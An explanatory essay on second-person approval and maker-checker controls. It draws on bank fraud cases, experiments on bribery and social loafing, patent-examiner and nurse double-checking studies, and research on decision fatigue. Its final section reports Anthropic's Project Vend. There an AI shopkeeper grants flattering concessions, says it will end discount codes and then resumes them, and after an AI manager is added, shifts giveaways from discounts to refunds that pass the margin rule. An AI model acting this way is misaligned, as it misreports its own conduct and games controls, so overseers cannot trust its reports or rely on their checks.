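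Software could have compared PNB's list of messages with its ledger entries every night, without any judgement about diamonds or creditworthiness. An accounting partner at Ernst & Young told Reuters that most private banks in India had connected the two systems, so that sending a letter recorded it automatically. This is a stronger control than reconciliation because it removes the chance to leave the entry out. But even if Shetty's letters had appeared in the ledger, someone at PNB would still have had to look at it and ask why three companies without a credit limit owed the bank hundreds of millions of dollars.

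The low commissions were another clue. According to the PNB manager who described the procedure, the bank should have charged about 237 crore rupees on the 150 unpaid letters but collected less than eight crore. The shortfall would have been hard to notice, however, because the ledger didn't show that anyone owed the money.

Reconciliation usually happens after a transaction, so its value depends on whether the bank can still reverse it. Citi could undo the $81 trillion within hours because both accounts were on its own ledger. It discovered the Revlon mistake within a day, but other people already had the money, so Citi spent two years in court. A bank can reduce this risk by reconciling before it releases the money, which makes reconciliation a preventive control. Citibank, for example, could have held the wires until software had matched them against Revlon's deposit.

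### Whether a third approver would have helped

The Quint reports that PNB responded to the fraud by requiring three officers instead of two for every SWIFT message. From 22 February 2018, one officer had to create the message, another had to verify it and a third had to authorise it. The bank also limited the amounts that officers could handle according to their seniority.

Three people handled the Revlon payment, and it went wrong because they shared a misconception about how Flexcube worked. A fourth person who had learned Flexcube from the same colleagues would probably have approved it too. Citibank needed someone who had read the manual, or a screen that showed the total about to leave the bank.

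In the $81 trillion case, the checker missed an error that anyone who read the amount would have recognized, so another approver might well have caught it. The employee who did catch it was looking at balances. A limit on the amount field would have cost less than either another approver or a balance check.

At Brady House the roles were separate only on paper. A third role would have made the alleged fraud harder if the person in it had guarded their password and felt free to refuse. But in a branch where colleagues lent each other their logins to get through the morning, Shetty might just have borrowed that password too.

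## Laboratory tests of two approvers against one

Records from shops and banks rarely show what would have happened if one person had decided alone. An experimenter can find out by having some people make a decision alone and others make the same decision in pairs. Economists have done this with bribes and psychologists with inspection tasks, so the experiments cover both dishonest approvers and honest ones who don't look closely enough.

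### Bribing one official or two

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran a bribery game with 192 participants at the University of Munich. Some played bribers and others played officials, although the instructions used neutral words. Each round had up to three steps:

1. The briber, who starts with 12 points, offers the official between 0 and 12 of them. The experimenter triples the offer, because a poor official would value the money more than a rich firm does.
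2. The official accepts or rejects the offer. An official who rejects it keeps only the untripled amount, the rest goes to the public, and the round ends.
3. An official who has accepted decides whether to do the briber a favour. This costs the official 4 points, gives the briber 16 and costs the public 24. If the official keeps the bribe and does nothing, the public loses only 4.

In most sessions, "the public" was four other participants chosen at random. In two of the eight, it was Doctors Without Borders, which received a donation.

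If the briber offers 5 points and gets the favour, the briber and the official each finish the round with 23. The official could finish with 27 by keeping the bribe and doing nothing. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so a cheated briber might stop offering bribes.

To test the four-eyes principle, Schikora replaced the single official with two who decided jointly. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange text messages. If they didn't reach agreement, the choice that blocked the corrupt deal took effect, so either official could veto the deal.

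Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time when each official received the full tripled bribe and 42% when the officials split it.

If two officials each went along with a quarter of deals, and decided independently, both would go along with only about 6% (25% of 25%). The 6% figure is rough because success depends on the size of the bribe. Suppose half the bribes are large enough to work on any official half the time, and the other half never work. Then one official would go along with 25% of deals, and two independent officials with 12.5%. But whatever the mix of bribes, adding an independent official with a veto could not raise the rate above 25%.

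Bribers offered slightly more to pairs, but this doesn't explain the result. The average offer was 3.2 points to a single official and 3.6 to two who each received the full amount, a difference that could be due to chance. Bribers offered an average of 4.2 when the two officials had to split the money, apparently to make up for the smaller shares. The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference in percentages between one official and two was statistically significant in both versions.

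### Officials who gave up their veto

The two officials often disagreed at first about whether to do the favour. When each received the full bribe, they disagreed in 51 of 160 deals, and the briber still got the favour in 37 of those. When they split the bribe, they disagreed in 93 of 240 deals, and the briber still got the favour in 49 of those. If the reluctant official had always held out, corrupt deals would have succeeded about 24% of the time with full bribes and 22% with split bribes, about as often as with one official.

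Officials in pairs also seem to have been more willing from the start. About 40% of their first choices favoured the deal, compared with 25% of single officials' decisions. Sharing the blame may have made the favour easier to do, or a chat in an earlier round may have persuaded some of them.

Schikora sorted the chat messages into 132 statements. Of these, 63 argued for doing the favour, usually because the briber would then keep paying. Another 11 argued for refusing it so that the briber would offer more next time. Only 16 mentioned the harm to others, and 11 of those also included an argument about money. When somebody raised the harm, a reply in favour of keeping the briber happy usually followed, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

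Pairs seem to have acted on this reasoning. Schikora estimated that an offer of 2 points succeeded about 15% of the time with a single official and 9% with a pair who each received the full bribe. An offer of 8 points succeeded more often with the pair, at an estimated 72% compared with 56% for the single official.

Schikora concludes that two people are better than one at working out how to make money over ten rounds. On this view, some officials deciding alone stayed out of corrupt deals because they had ended the arrangement by taking the bribe and doing nothing in return, not because they were honest. A second person who shares the profits can talk them out of that mistake.

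### Experiments with a different result

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side, as in a firm that requires two employees to agree before it pays anyone. The second person made no difference when the game lasted one round, but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

Repetition therefore doesn't always make pairs more corrupt. One possible reason for the difference is that a briber pays first and may get nothing back, so a cautious partner has a good argument against paying. Schikora's officials had already received the money when they decided whether to do the favour. An employee whom customers bribe to approve refunds is in the official's position, so Schikora's version is the closer comparison.

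Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* counts three experiments on the four-eyes principle, of which two found more corruption under the rule and one found less. A later experiment, in Fan, Ying and colleagues' *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (2019), found that the rule helped to prevent corruption, but that adding intermediaries with information cancelled out the whole benefit. REKK, the group accused of bribing Amazon staff, was also an intermediary, so a second approver might have done less to stop it than the need to bribe one more person suggests.

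Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) tested whether deciding with a partner makes people less willing to take money from strangers, in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, a University of Innsbruck working paper. They recruited 186 finance professionals, who may work under the four-eyes principle, and 222 students. Each participant had 25 points and could take any share, in steps of 10%, of the 25 points belonging to each of 16 other people. Everyone made this choice once alone and once with a partner, in random order. Partners discussed the choice by text chat and had to agree on one answer.

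| | Average share taken alone | Average share taken in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| Finance professionals | 64.1% | 66.6% |

Neither difference between deciding alone and in pairs was statistically significant. The researchers then analysed the data in 960 ways, for example by adjusting for age and gender or leaving out people who answered unusually fast or slowly, and found no significant difference in any of them. Both the professionals and the people whose money was at stake had expected pairs of professionals to take less than professionals deciding alone. This exploratory finding suggests that people trust the four-eyes principle more than the results justify.

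Taking the money broke no rule in this game, and a partner who wanted to take nothing could not impose that choice. So although the experiment shows that deciding with a partner didn't make people more generous, it doesn't test whether a checker would stop a colleague from breaking a rule. Pairs may have been no greedier than individuals because they made only one joint decision and, unlike Schikora's officials, had no future income to protect.

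### Two people watching the same machine

Approvers can also fail without being paid to. They may put less effort into a task because others share it, a tendency called social loafing. It is more likely when nobody can tell who did what, and when one person's work only duplicates another's. Second-person approval can easily meet both conditions, since the checker repeats some of the maker's work and a correct outcome doesn't show which of them was careful.

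In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. Each had to order chemicals, change the coolant and monitor an automated system at the same time. The system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another, 144 times in 48 minutes. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening two readings. They believed the system could make mistakes, although it never did.

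Half of the participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system, and that only their joint result would count. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked, pairs averaged 125, which was not significantly better than one person working alone.

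If both partners had worked as hard as people working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137 together. Loafing therefore eliminated roughly half of the 25 extra checks that a second person could have added. The partners also checked slightly less over time, whereas people working alone checked slightly more.

That experiment measured effort but not missed errors, because the system never failed. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek reported two experiments on a similar task that did include failures. People who worked in pairs and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the pairs' combined results were no better than those of one person.

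A 25% drop in the number of failures each person finds can remove most of the benefit of adding a second person. Suppose one person working alone finds 80 of 100 failures. Two such people working independently would find 96 between them. If each finds 60 instead, they would find 84 between them, only four more than one person working alone.

Some pairs in the 2018 experiments expected feedback on their own performance. They monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals. Feedback may therefore be a fairly cheap remedy, since it requires no extra staff, but only for an employer that can find out which approvals were wrong.

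### Inspecting boards after a robot

In the control room, both people monitored the machine at the same time, rather than in sequence like a maker and a checker. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested the maker-checker sequence with a robot as the maker. Forty-two students inspected 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. Half of them worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked defects, and they had to catch any it had missed.

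Panda's inspections were staged, which let the researchers control its mistakes. It marked all 72 defects on the first 240 boards, then missed five of the 24 on the last 80. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for people working after Panda. In the earlier arithmetic, the checker's miss rate on defects the maker had passed rose from about 15% to 34%.

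Participants could see a board clearly only through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers knew where they had looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered about the same area, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their effort and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after Panda looked at the boards less attentively. If so, a manager who wanted to know whether staff were checking properly would learn little from the time they spent on each request.

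Social loafing is only one explanation. By the time Panda made its first mistake, people in its group had inspected 240 boards on which it had missed no defects. They may have trusted the robot because it had been accurate so far, rather than because they felt less responsible. People are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear, even when they work alone. A comparison group that inspected boards with equally few defects and no robot could have separated these explanations.

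The evidence is also thin, with five missed defects and about 20 people in each group. The difference was statistically significant as reported, but the test statistic suggests that it would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the robot helped. Onnasch expects bigger losses in real work. She told Robohub in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it lasted only about 90 minutes.

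### When two inspectors did better than one

Two later experiments were more favourable to double-checking. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images resembling mammograms for the letter E. Es were rare, and the images also contained Fs as decoys.

In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and neither inspector loafed. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71% between them, slightly more than the 65% expected from two people working independently.

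In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable colleague. As with Panda, the marks were correct for the first 240 images, but this time all nine targets in the last 80 were unmarked. Second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine on average, compared with 3.2 for people working alone. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. First inspectors, who knew a colleague would see their marks, worked at least as hard as people working alone. Similarly, the Swiss loan officers showed no sign of slacking when a credit officer would review their ratings.

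Pairs in the second experiment found 67% of the targets in the last 80 images, but Cymek calculated this by combining the results of people who had never passed work to each other. The second inspectors saw no marks on those images, whatever the real first inspectors had found. In a real pair, they would have seen some correct marks, which might have reassured them that their colleague was still paying attention.

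Earlier studies described by Cymek found more loafing. In a simulated chemical plant, people who could see a reliable colleague's quality ratings checked far less themselves, although the pairs still caught more defects than individuals did. Those participants were also doing other tasks at the same time, which may explain why they relied on the colleague more. In another study, people checking a document spent less time on it and missed more errors if a reliable colleague had already checked it, but not if an unreliable one had.

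A checker may therefore check less carefully when the maker is good. This can be sensible, because a careful colleague leaves fewer mistakes to find. But the checker may then not notice when the colleague becomes tired or careless, or meets a kind of mistake they don't recognise. Hiding the maker's decision would help, but a manager can't approve a refund without knowing that the cashier has proposed it. A shop could still hide the cashier's reason until the manager had looked at the item and the purchase record.

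### How closely these tasks resemble approving a refund

The experiments differ in who gains from saying yes and in how long the partners work together.

| Experiment | Who gains from saying yes | Partners | Result with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schikora: bribes | Both officials | The same pair for ten rounds | More corrupt deals |
| Bachler and colleagues: taking money | Both partners, if drawn for payment | Strangers who decide once | No difference |
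| Cymek and colleagues: control room | Neither | The same pair for 48 minutes | Fewer checks by each person |
| Cymek and colleagues: circuit boards | Not the inspector | The same robot for about 90 minutes | More defects missed by the person |
| Cymek: simulated mammograms | Neither | The same supposed partner for about an hour | More targets found by the pair |

An ordinary refund falls between these. The manager doesn't get a share of the money, but approving the refund ends an argument and may protect a bonus that depends on customer satisfaction. The cashier and manager may work together for years, so they have more reason than Schikora's anonymous officials to avoid a quarrel. But most customers won't come back with another offer, and the hope of future payments was the main argument in Schikora's chats.

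Schikora's experiment is therefore most relevant to approvers who both take bribes or both earn a bonus from the same sales. Even there, it leaves out an important risk, because neither official could report the other. When a warehouse worker asks a colleague to approve a false return, the colleague may go to the police.

The inspection experiments are closer to the routine work of a manager who approves one honest refund after another. But inspectors could mark a defect with one click, without having to refuse a customer. They could also find every defect by looking carefully, while a manager who looks carefully at a refund won't always see that the customer was invented.

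## What heavy workload does to people who approve requests

An eight-hour shift leaves perhaps 390 minutes for approving requests, after breaks and other work. That gives an approver 6.5 minutes per request if she gets 60 a day, but only 39 seconds if she gets 600.

A proper check of a refund for damaged goods could easily take the full 6.5 minutes. The approver might need 30 seconds to read the request, two minutes to review the order and the customer's earlier refunds, one minute to find the rule that applies, and three minutes to study the photographs and read the customer's messages. If she has only 39 seconds, she has nine seconds left for the other steps after reading the request.

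A busy approver will probably first skip the steps that require opening another screen or asking a colleague. She will probably still look at the amount, because it is already in front of her. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, which describes a simulation of giving opioid painkillers to patients, reports a similar pattern among hospital staff. The participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. Nearly half checked the dose, but each of the other steps was done by fewer than 30%. The dose, like the amount of a refund, is the obvious number to check, though the participants may have skipped steps for reasons other than lack of time.

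Even a slight overload puts pressure on a careful approver. If 66 requests arrive each day and she can properly check 60, she is a full day behind after ten working days, and customers then wait an extra day. She can catch up only by spending less time on each request or approving some without reading them.

### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence on what people do with less time per request comes from the US Patent Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The office sets the hours by technology and the examiner's pay grade, and enforces them through quotas. Each promotion cuts the time allowed by roughly 10% to 15%. For an application about artificial intelligence, a GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4.

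Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to measure the effect of time. They collected more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners had decided by July 2012. In simplified form, they estimated

Gₐᵢₜ = αᵢ + yₜ + βPᵢₜ + γEᵢₜ + ε.

G is 1 if examiner i granted application a in year t, and 0 if not. P is the examiner's pay grade and E is their years of experience. y is the effect of the year, and ε is the unexplained variation. α is the examiner's own tendency to grant patents, so β reflects how the same person's decisions changed after a promotion, rather than how senior examiners differ from junior ones.

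As patent examiners rose from pay grade GS-7 to GS-14, their time per application fell by about half. Their grant rate, which averaged 68%, rose by 19 percentage points, or by 10 points after controlling for experience. Examiners also seem to have searched less. Patents list relevant earlier inventions, and the share found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by two to five percentage points. They also made relatively fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the longest to prepare because the examiner must combine several earlier inventions.

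The additional patents appear to have been worse. Some applicants also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices approved about 44% of these American patents. The rate was seven points lower for patents that examiners granted at GS-14 than for those the same examiners granted at GS-7. A foreign refusal doesn't prove that the American examiner was wrong, but there is no obvious reason for refusals to increase after an examiner's promotion unless the examiner had become less selective.

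Promotion to the top grades also lets examiners sign off their own decisions, so they might grant more patents because nobody is checking. But Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which didn't formally change supervision. Lighter supervision also wouldn't explain why rejections for obviousness fell more than other rejections. And grant rates jumped after a promotion but then declined as examiners spent years in the same grade, which looks more like examiners gradually adapting to a tighter schedule than supervisors relaxing.

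Patent examiners who ran short of time had a good reason to grant applications. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't set out grounds for rejecting it must grant it. A grant requires almost no written justification. Even a poorly argued rejection takes longer to write, and the applicant can reply to it, which gives the examiner more work.

### Nurses who sign for each other's checks

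Hospital staff who are short of time can check differently but still sign the same thing. Many children's hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

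Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed some kind of double check for 93.5% of these, so an audit of signatures would have looked reassuring. But only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. For the other 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. A nurse who hears "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" knows which answer her colleague expects.

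Where policy required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error (doses with an error divided by doses without) were 11% lower with a double check, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The range is this wide partly because only 231 of these doses had no check or an incomplete one. The results therefore don't rule out a modest benefit from primed checks. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to conclude much about them.

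Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these than for doses where the check was optional and nurses didn't do it. A nurse who asks for a check because something worries her may get a more attentive answer than one who needs a signature. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful, or less busy at the time, so the checks themselves may not have prevented the errors.

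Westbrook and colleagues didn't compare busy shifts with quiet ones. Evidence that workload contributed comes from *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observation and interview study in children's units. It attributes primed checks to a lack of people and time, and calls the process "performative at best". But some nurses also thought a full second check was pointless for a familiar medicine and patient. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That nurse might not check it again even with more staff on the unit. Social loafing, as in the control room experiments, could also lead a nurse with plenty of time to skip a full check.

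The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, almost exactly the time an approver with 60 refunds a day can spend on one refund. An approver can therefore have enough time to check each refund and still do little more than agree with the proposer.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and finish her own check before looking at the first nurse's. This gives her a chance to disagree, but she has to redo the work rather than listen to a summary, which is a lot to ask on a ward short of nurses.

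Other hospital studies are more favorable to double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double checks, but it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent.

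### Credit officers through the day

Patent examiners with too little time approved more applications. Credit officers at a large bank refused more requests at the times of day when they were probably tired, but this effect was much smaller.

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) analysed 26,501 decisions that 30 full-time bank officers made in March 2016 on requests to restructure business loans. In such a request, a company that is struggling to pay asks for easier terms, and the bank must either accept less than the company originally promised or risk a larger loss if it stops paying. Software had already dealt with the simpler requests. On average, each officer decided 46 requests a day and approved 40%.

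Baer and Schnall adjusted for the size of the loan, the company's credit rating, the officer and several other factors. A typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11:00. The chance was three percentage points below that between 11:00 and noon, and four points below it between noon and 14:00. Approval rates recovered from about 15:00, after most officers had probably eaten lunch, and fell again by nearly four points after 17:00.

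Baer and Schnall favour decision fatigue as the explanation, the idea that making many decisions tires people and pushes them towards the option that takes the least mental effort. They treated rejection as that option. They estimate that if the officers had been as willing to approve requests all day as they were before 11:00, the bank would have approved 569 more requests and collected an extra $509,023 that month.

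That estimate is less certain than the pattern behind it. It comes from only about 32 additional repaid loans averaging roughly $16,000 each. The median balance was $3,570, so a few large loans probably account for much of the money. The estimate also doesn't subtract what the bank would have given up by easing the terms, and it assumes that approval itself made customers more likely to repay. Customers whose requests were approved repaid more often (53% compared with 39%), but officers may have identified reliable customers using information that wasn't in the bank's database.

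The midday drop could also come from differences in the requests themselves. The bank's software assigned requests in sequence, so officers couldn't save the easy ones for the morning. This made the work similar across officers, but requests at noon could still have been riskier than those at nine. Baer and Schnall found that repayment barely varied with the hour of the decision, which suggests that the requests were about equally risky all day.

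The study is also only indirect evidence about workload. It compares hours of the day rather than busy and quiet days, and it treats an officer who decided ten requests before lunch the same as one who decided fifty. The bank's records also didn't show when officers took breaks.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue is a 2011 study of Israeli parole decisions by Danziger and colleagues. Judges were about 60 percentage points more likely to grant parole at the start of a session or just after a break than at the end. *Impossibly hungry judges*, published in Nautilus, argues that this difference is too large to be a psychological effect, because psychological effects of that size are usually true almost by definition.

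Critics have suggested that case order explains at least part of the pattern. The court may have heard some kinds of case earlier in each session. Also, if granting parole takes longer than refusing it, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the morning with a run of refusals, even if she is alert. Credit officers also took longer to approve requests (12.9 minutes) than to reject them (11.2 minutes), but the midday drop remained after Baer and Schnall adjusted for the time spent on each case.

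A much larger study of judges found a smaller and less consistent effect. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, examined about 96,000 hearings in an American city, at which 41 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial or impose conditions such as bail. Adjusted for the charges, the defendant's record and other factors, release rates fell by about six percentage points in the hours before lunch and before dinner. If rest had restored the judges, the rates should have recovered after the meal, but they stayed flat for the rest of the shift.

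Shroff and Vamvourellis also looked at how often judges agreed with the prosecutor, which is closer to what a checker does with a maker's proposal. The agreement rate didn't change with the time of day or after a meal. But the measure of agreement was broad, so a judge who set bail at $1,000 when the prosecutor asked for $50,000 still counted as agreeing.

The most careful test of decision fatigue found no effect. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. A journal accepted the research plan before the researchers had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls, so they could not try several definitions of fatigue and report only the one that showed an effect.

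The researchers mainly compared nurses between 13:00 and 17:00, when two shifts overlapped. Morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had just started and had taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in practically random order. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for the type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe. They also compared calls before and after breaks.

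Neither prediction held in either comparison. In each of the four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. Andersson and colleagues did find the pattern that many earlier researchers had taken for decision fatigue when they looked only at the time of day. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to about 15% of calls at 08:00 and 19% at 18:00. The likely reason is that different people call in the evening, for example because their local clinic has closed.

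This makes the other time-of-day studies less convincing, including many of those showing that doctors prescribe more antibiotics late in the day. But it doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one among credit officers, whose odds of rejection rose by about 20% around lunchtime. In the comparison of shifts, the Swedish data are compatible with tired nurses having up to 20% higher odds of giving their usual rating. The comparison before and after breaks is less compatible with an effect of that size. The nurses also used software that guided them through each call, which may have helped tired nurses ask the same questions as rested ones.

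The number of decisions people make may do more harm than the time of day when they make them. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, which covers 23 articles, includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. Their forecasts were less accurate when they had issued many in one day. But analysts may be busiest on days when many companies publish news, and earnings may also be hardest to predict on those days.

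### Drifting towards the easiest answer

The studies measured different things, so the sizes in this table aren't directly comparable, but the directions are.

| People deciding | What changed | Answer that became more common | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | About half as much time per application | Grant the patent | 10 to 19 points |
| Credit officers | Around midday and after 17:00 | Reject the request | Up to about 4 points |
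| Judges before trial | The hours before lunch and dinner | Impose bail or another condition | About 6 points |
| Telephone nurses | Six more hours of work | Neither of the predicted answers | No effect found |

Overload doesn't always make people approve more. Overloaded people may drift towards whichever answer takes the least effort and provokes the least complaint, which could explain the behaviour of both the examiners and the credit officers. An examiner's easiest answer is a grant, which needs no reasons and brings no reply from the applicant. Rejection may be easier for a credit officer, because it was slightly quicker and a disappointed company would presumably complain to its relationship manager at the bank rather than to the officer. The hypothesis also fits the hospital nurses, since agreeing with a colleague is easier than repeating her work.

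Andersson and colleagues criticize research on decision fatigue in general because the direction of the effect is rarely obvious beforehand, and almost any result can be explained afterwards. If the credit officers had approved more requests at midday, for example, somebody could have said that tired officers approve requests to avoid an argument.

By that standard, the patent study supports the hypothesis best, because the law determined which answer was easiest before anyone looked at the data. The credit study supports it less well. Baer and Schnall called rejection the default because officers rejected most requests, but that doesn't make it the easiest answer. They also counted counterproposals as rejections because the bank's system couldn't separate the two, and working out a counterproposal isn't the easiest answer.

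The evidence that a shortage of time affects decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that tiredness does. The Swedish result doesn't contradict the patent result, because the tired nurses could still spend about as long on a call as the rested ones. An approver with 39 seconds per refund is short of time, as the patent examiners were, even when well rested.

None of these studies measured how complaints affect decisions. The closest parallel to a shop customer who wants a refund may be a patient who wants antibiotics. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes the usual assumption that a prescription is the easier choice because it satisfies the patient, shortens the visit and takes less thought.

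### The easiest answer to a refund request

Most refunds are easier to approve than to refuse, both at a till and on a screen, because refusing takes longer and is more likely to bring a complaint. So if the hypothesis is right, overloaded approvers will let more bad refunds through, as the patent examiners seem to have done with bad applications.

A firm can instead make refusal the easiest answer, sometimes without meaning to. If requests expire when nobody answers them by the end of the day, an overloaded approver refuses every customer whose request she doesn't reach. She may also drift towards refusal if her manager questions every approval but never a refusal. This would save money on bad refunds, but it would also deny refunds to customers with broken kettles. If Baer and Schnall are even roughly right about the bank's losses, a drift towards refusal can cost the firm money too.

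A high approval rate on busy days wouldn't prove that approvers were checking less carefully, because the requests might be different. After Christmas, for example, a shop gets many more returns, and most are probably honest. A firm could separate the two explanations by copying the Swedish design. It would randomly assign requests to approvers with long or short queues on the same afternoon, include some requests it knows are bad, and compare what share of those each group approves.

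It could also test the role of effort by requiring half of the approvers to write a one-sentence justification for approvals as well as refusals. If approvers say yes because it is less work, they should approve fewer bad refunds when they are busy. If they don't have time to notice what is wrong, writing the extra sentence will leave them even less time, and they may approve more. People who approve AI agents' requests face a similar choice between a quick yes and a slower no, and software companies have begun to record how often these approvers say yes.

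### Sixty full checks or 600 glances

An approver with 390 minutes and 600 requests could give each one 39 seconds, or she could check 60 of them properly and let the other 540 through. Suppose that 30 of the 600 are bad, a full check catches 90% of the bad requests it covers, and a glance catches 10%.

| How she spends the 390 minutes | Bad requests she examines | Bad requests she stops |
|---|---|---|
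| A glance at all 600 | 30 | 3 |
| A full check of 60 chosen at random | 3 | About 3 |
| A full check of 60 that include half of the bad ones | 15 | About 14 |

Checking 60 random requests is no better than glancing at all of them. The firm does better by choosing carefully which ones to check, as the mortgage bank did by sending only riskier applications to its risk managers. Even then, more than half of the bad requests get through. The approver's work also becomes harder because she now sees only doubtful requests, and the firm can't expect her to decide them as quickly as the ordinary ones she used to see.

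There is weak evidence against checking selectively. *Medical error in neonatal units* reports a survey of 89 Italian newborn-care units. In some, a second nurse checked the preparation of every medicine, and in others only that of high-risk drugs. The units that checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year. However, units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything, which would be strange if missing checks had caused the errors. The units that checked only high-risk drugs may have introduced those checks after having many errors, or may have been more willing to report errors.

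## An AI manager approving an AI shopkeeper's discounts and refunds

A firm with more refund requests than its staff can check could have a second AI system approve them. Software can read every message at any hour and doesn't have to face an angry customer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried using an AI manager in Project Vend, the office shop it ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The manager approved most requests. Discounts fell, but refunds and store credits rose.

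### Claudius on its own

In the first phase, an agent called Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. It could grant concessions without asking anyone.

Anthropic reported in June 2025 that employees had talked the AI shopkeeper Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and that other customers then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

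Concessions caused only part of the shop's losses. Its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid, because Claudius quoted prices without researching them. A manager who approved only discounts would have missed this, since the full price was already too low.

### A manager with instructions to be strict

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase, in which Claudius got a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says in Latent Space's 2026 podcast *Reality* that they instructed Seymour to be "super capitalistic" because Claudius kept agreeing to give things away. Seymour set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions and to set prices that left a margin of at least 50%. This made Claudius the maker and Seymour the checker, though a person still had to approve stock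 purchases.

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused over 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many.

Seymour's refusals alone probably don't explain the drop in discounts. Suppose Claudius gave 500 discounts before Seymour arrived and 100 afterwards. If Seymour refused one discount request in nine, its overall refusal rate, Claudius made only about 112 requests. Almost all of the drop would then have come from discounts Claudius never requested, perhaps because it had to ask or because it now had a rule about margins. But Seymour may have been much stricter about discounts than about refunds, and Anthropic gives only the combined ratio.

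### From discounts to refunds

When a firm controls one kind of concession, staff who want to please customers can switch to another. The control can then look successful while the firm gives away as much as before. For example, a cashier who can no longer discount a friend's shopping can continue sweethearting by leaving an item unscanned.

Seymour's margin rule applied to prices, so a $10 item sold at full price still met the rule if Claudius later refunded the $10. Experienced loan officers at the Swiss banks similarly relied more on changes that credit officers rarely corrected.

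Replacing discounts with refunds can also increase the total cost. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2 in revenue, while a full refund costs $10. The table applies Anthropic's percentages to invented starting numbers.

| Concession | Value of each | Before the manager | After the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $2 | 100, worth $200 | 20, worth $40 |
| Free items | $10 | 10, worth $100 | 5, worth $50 |
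| Refunds | $10 | 10, worth $100 | 30, worth $300 |
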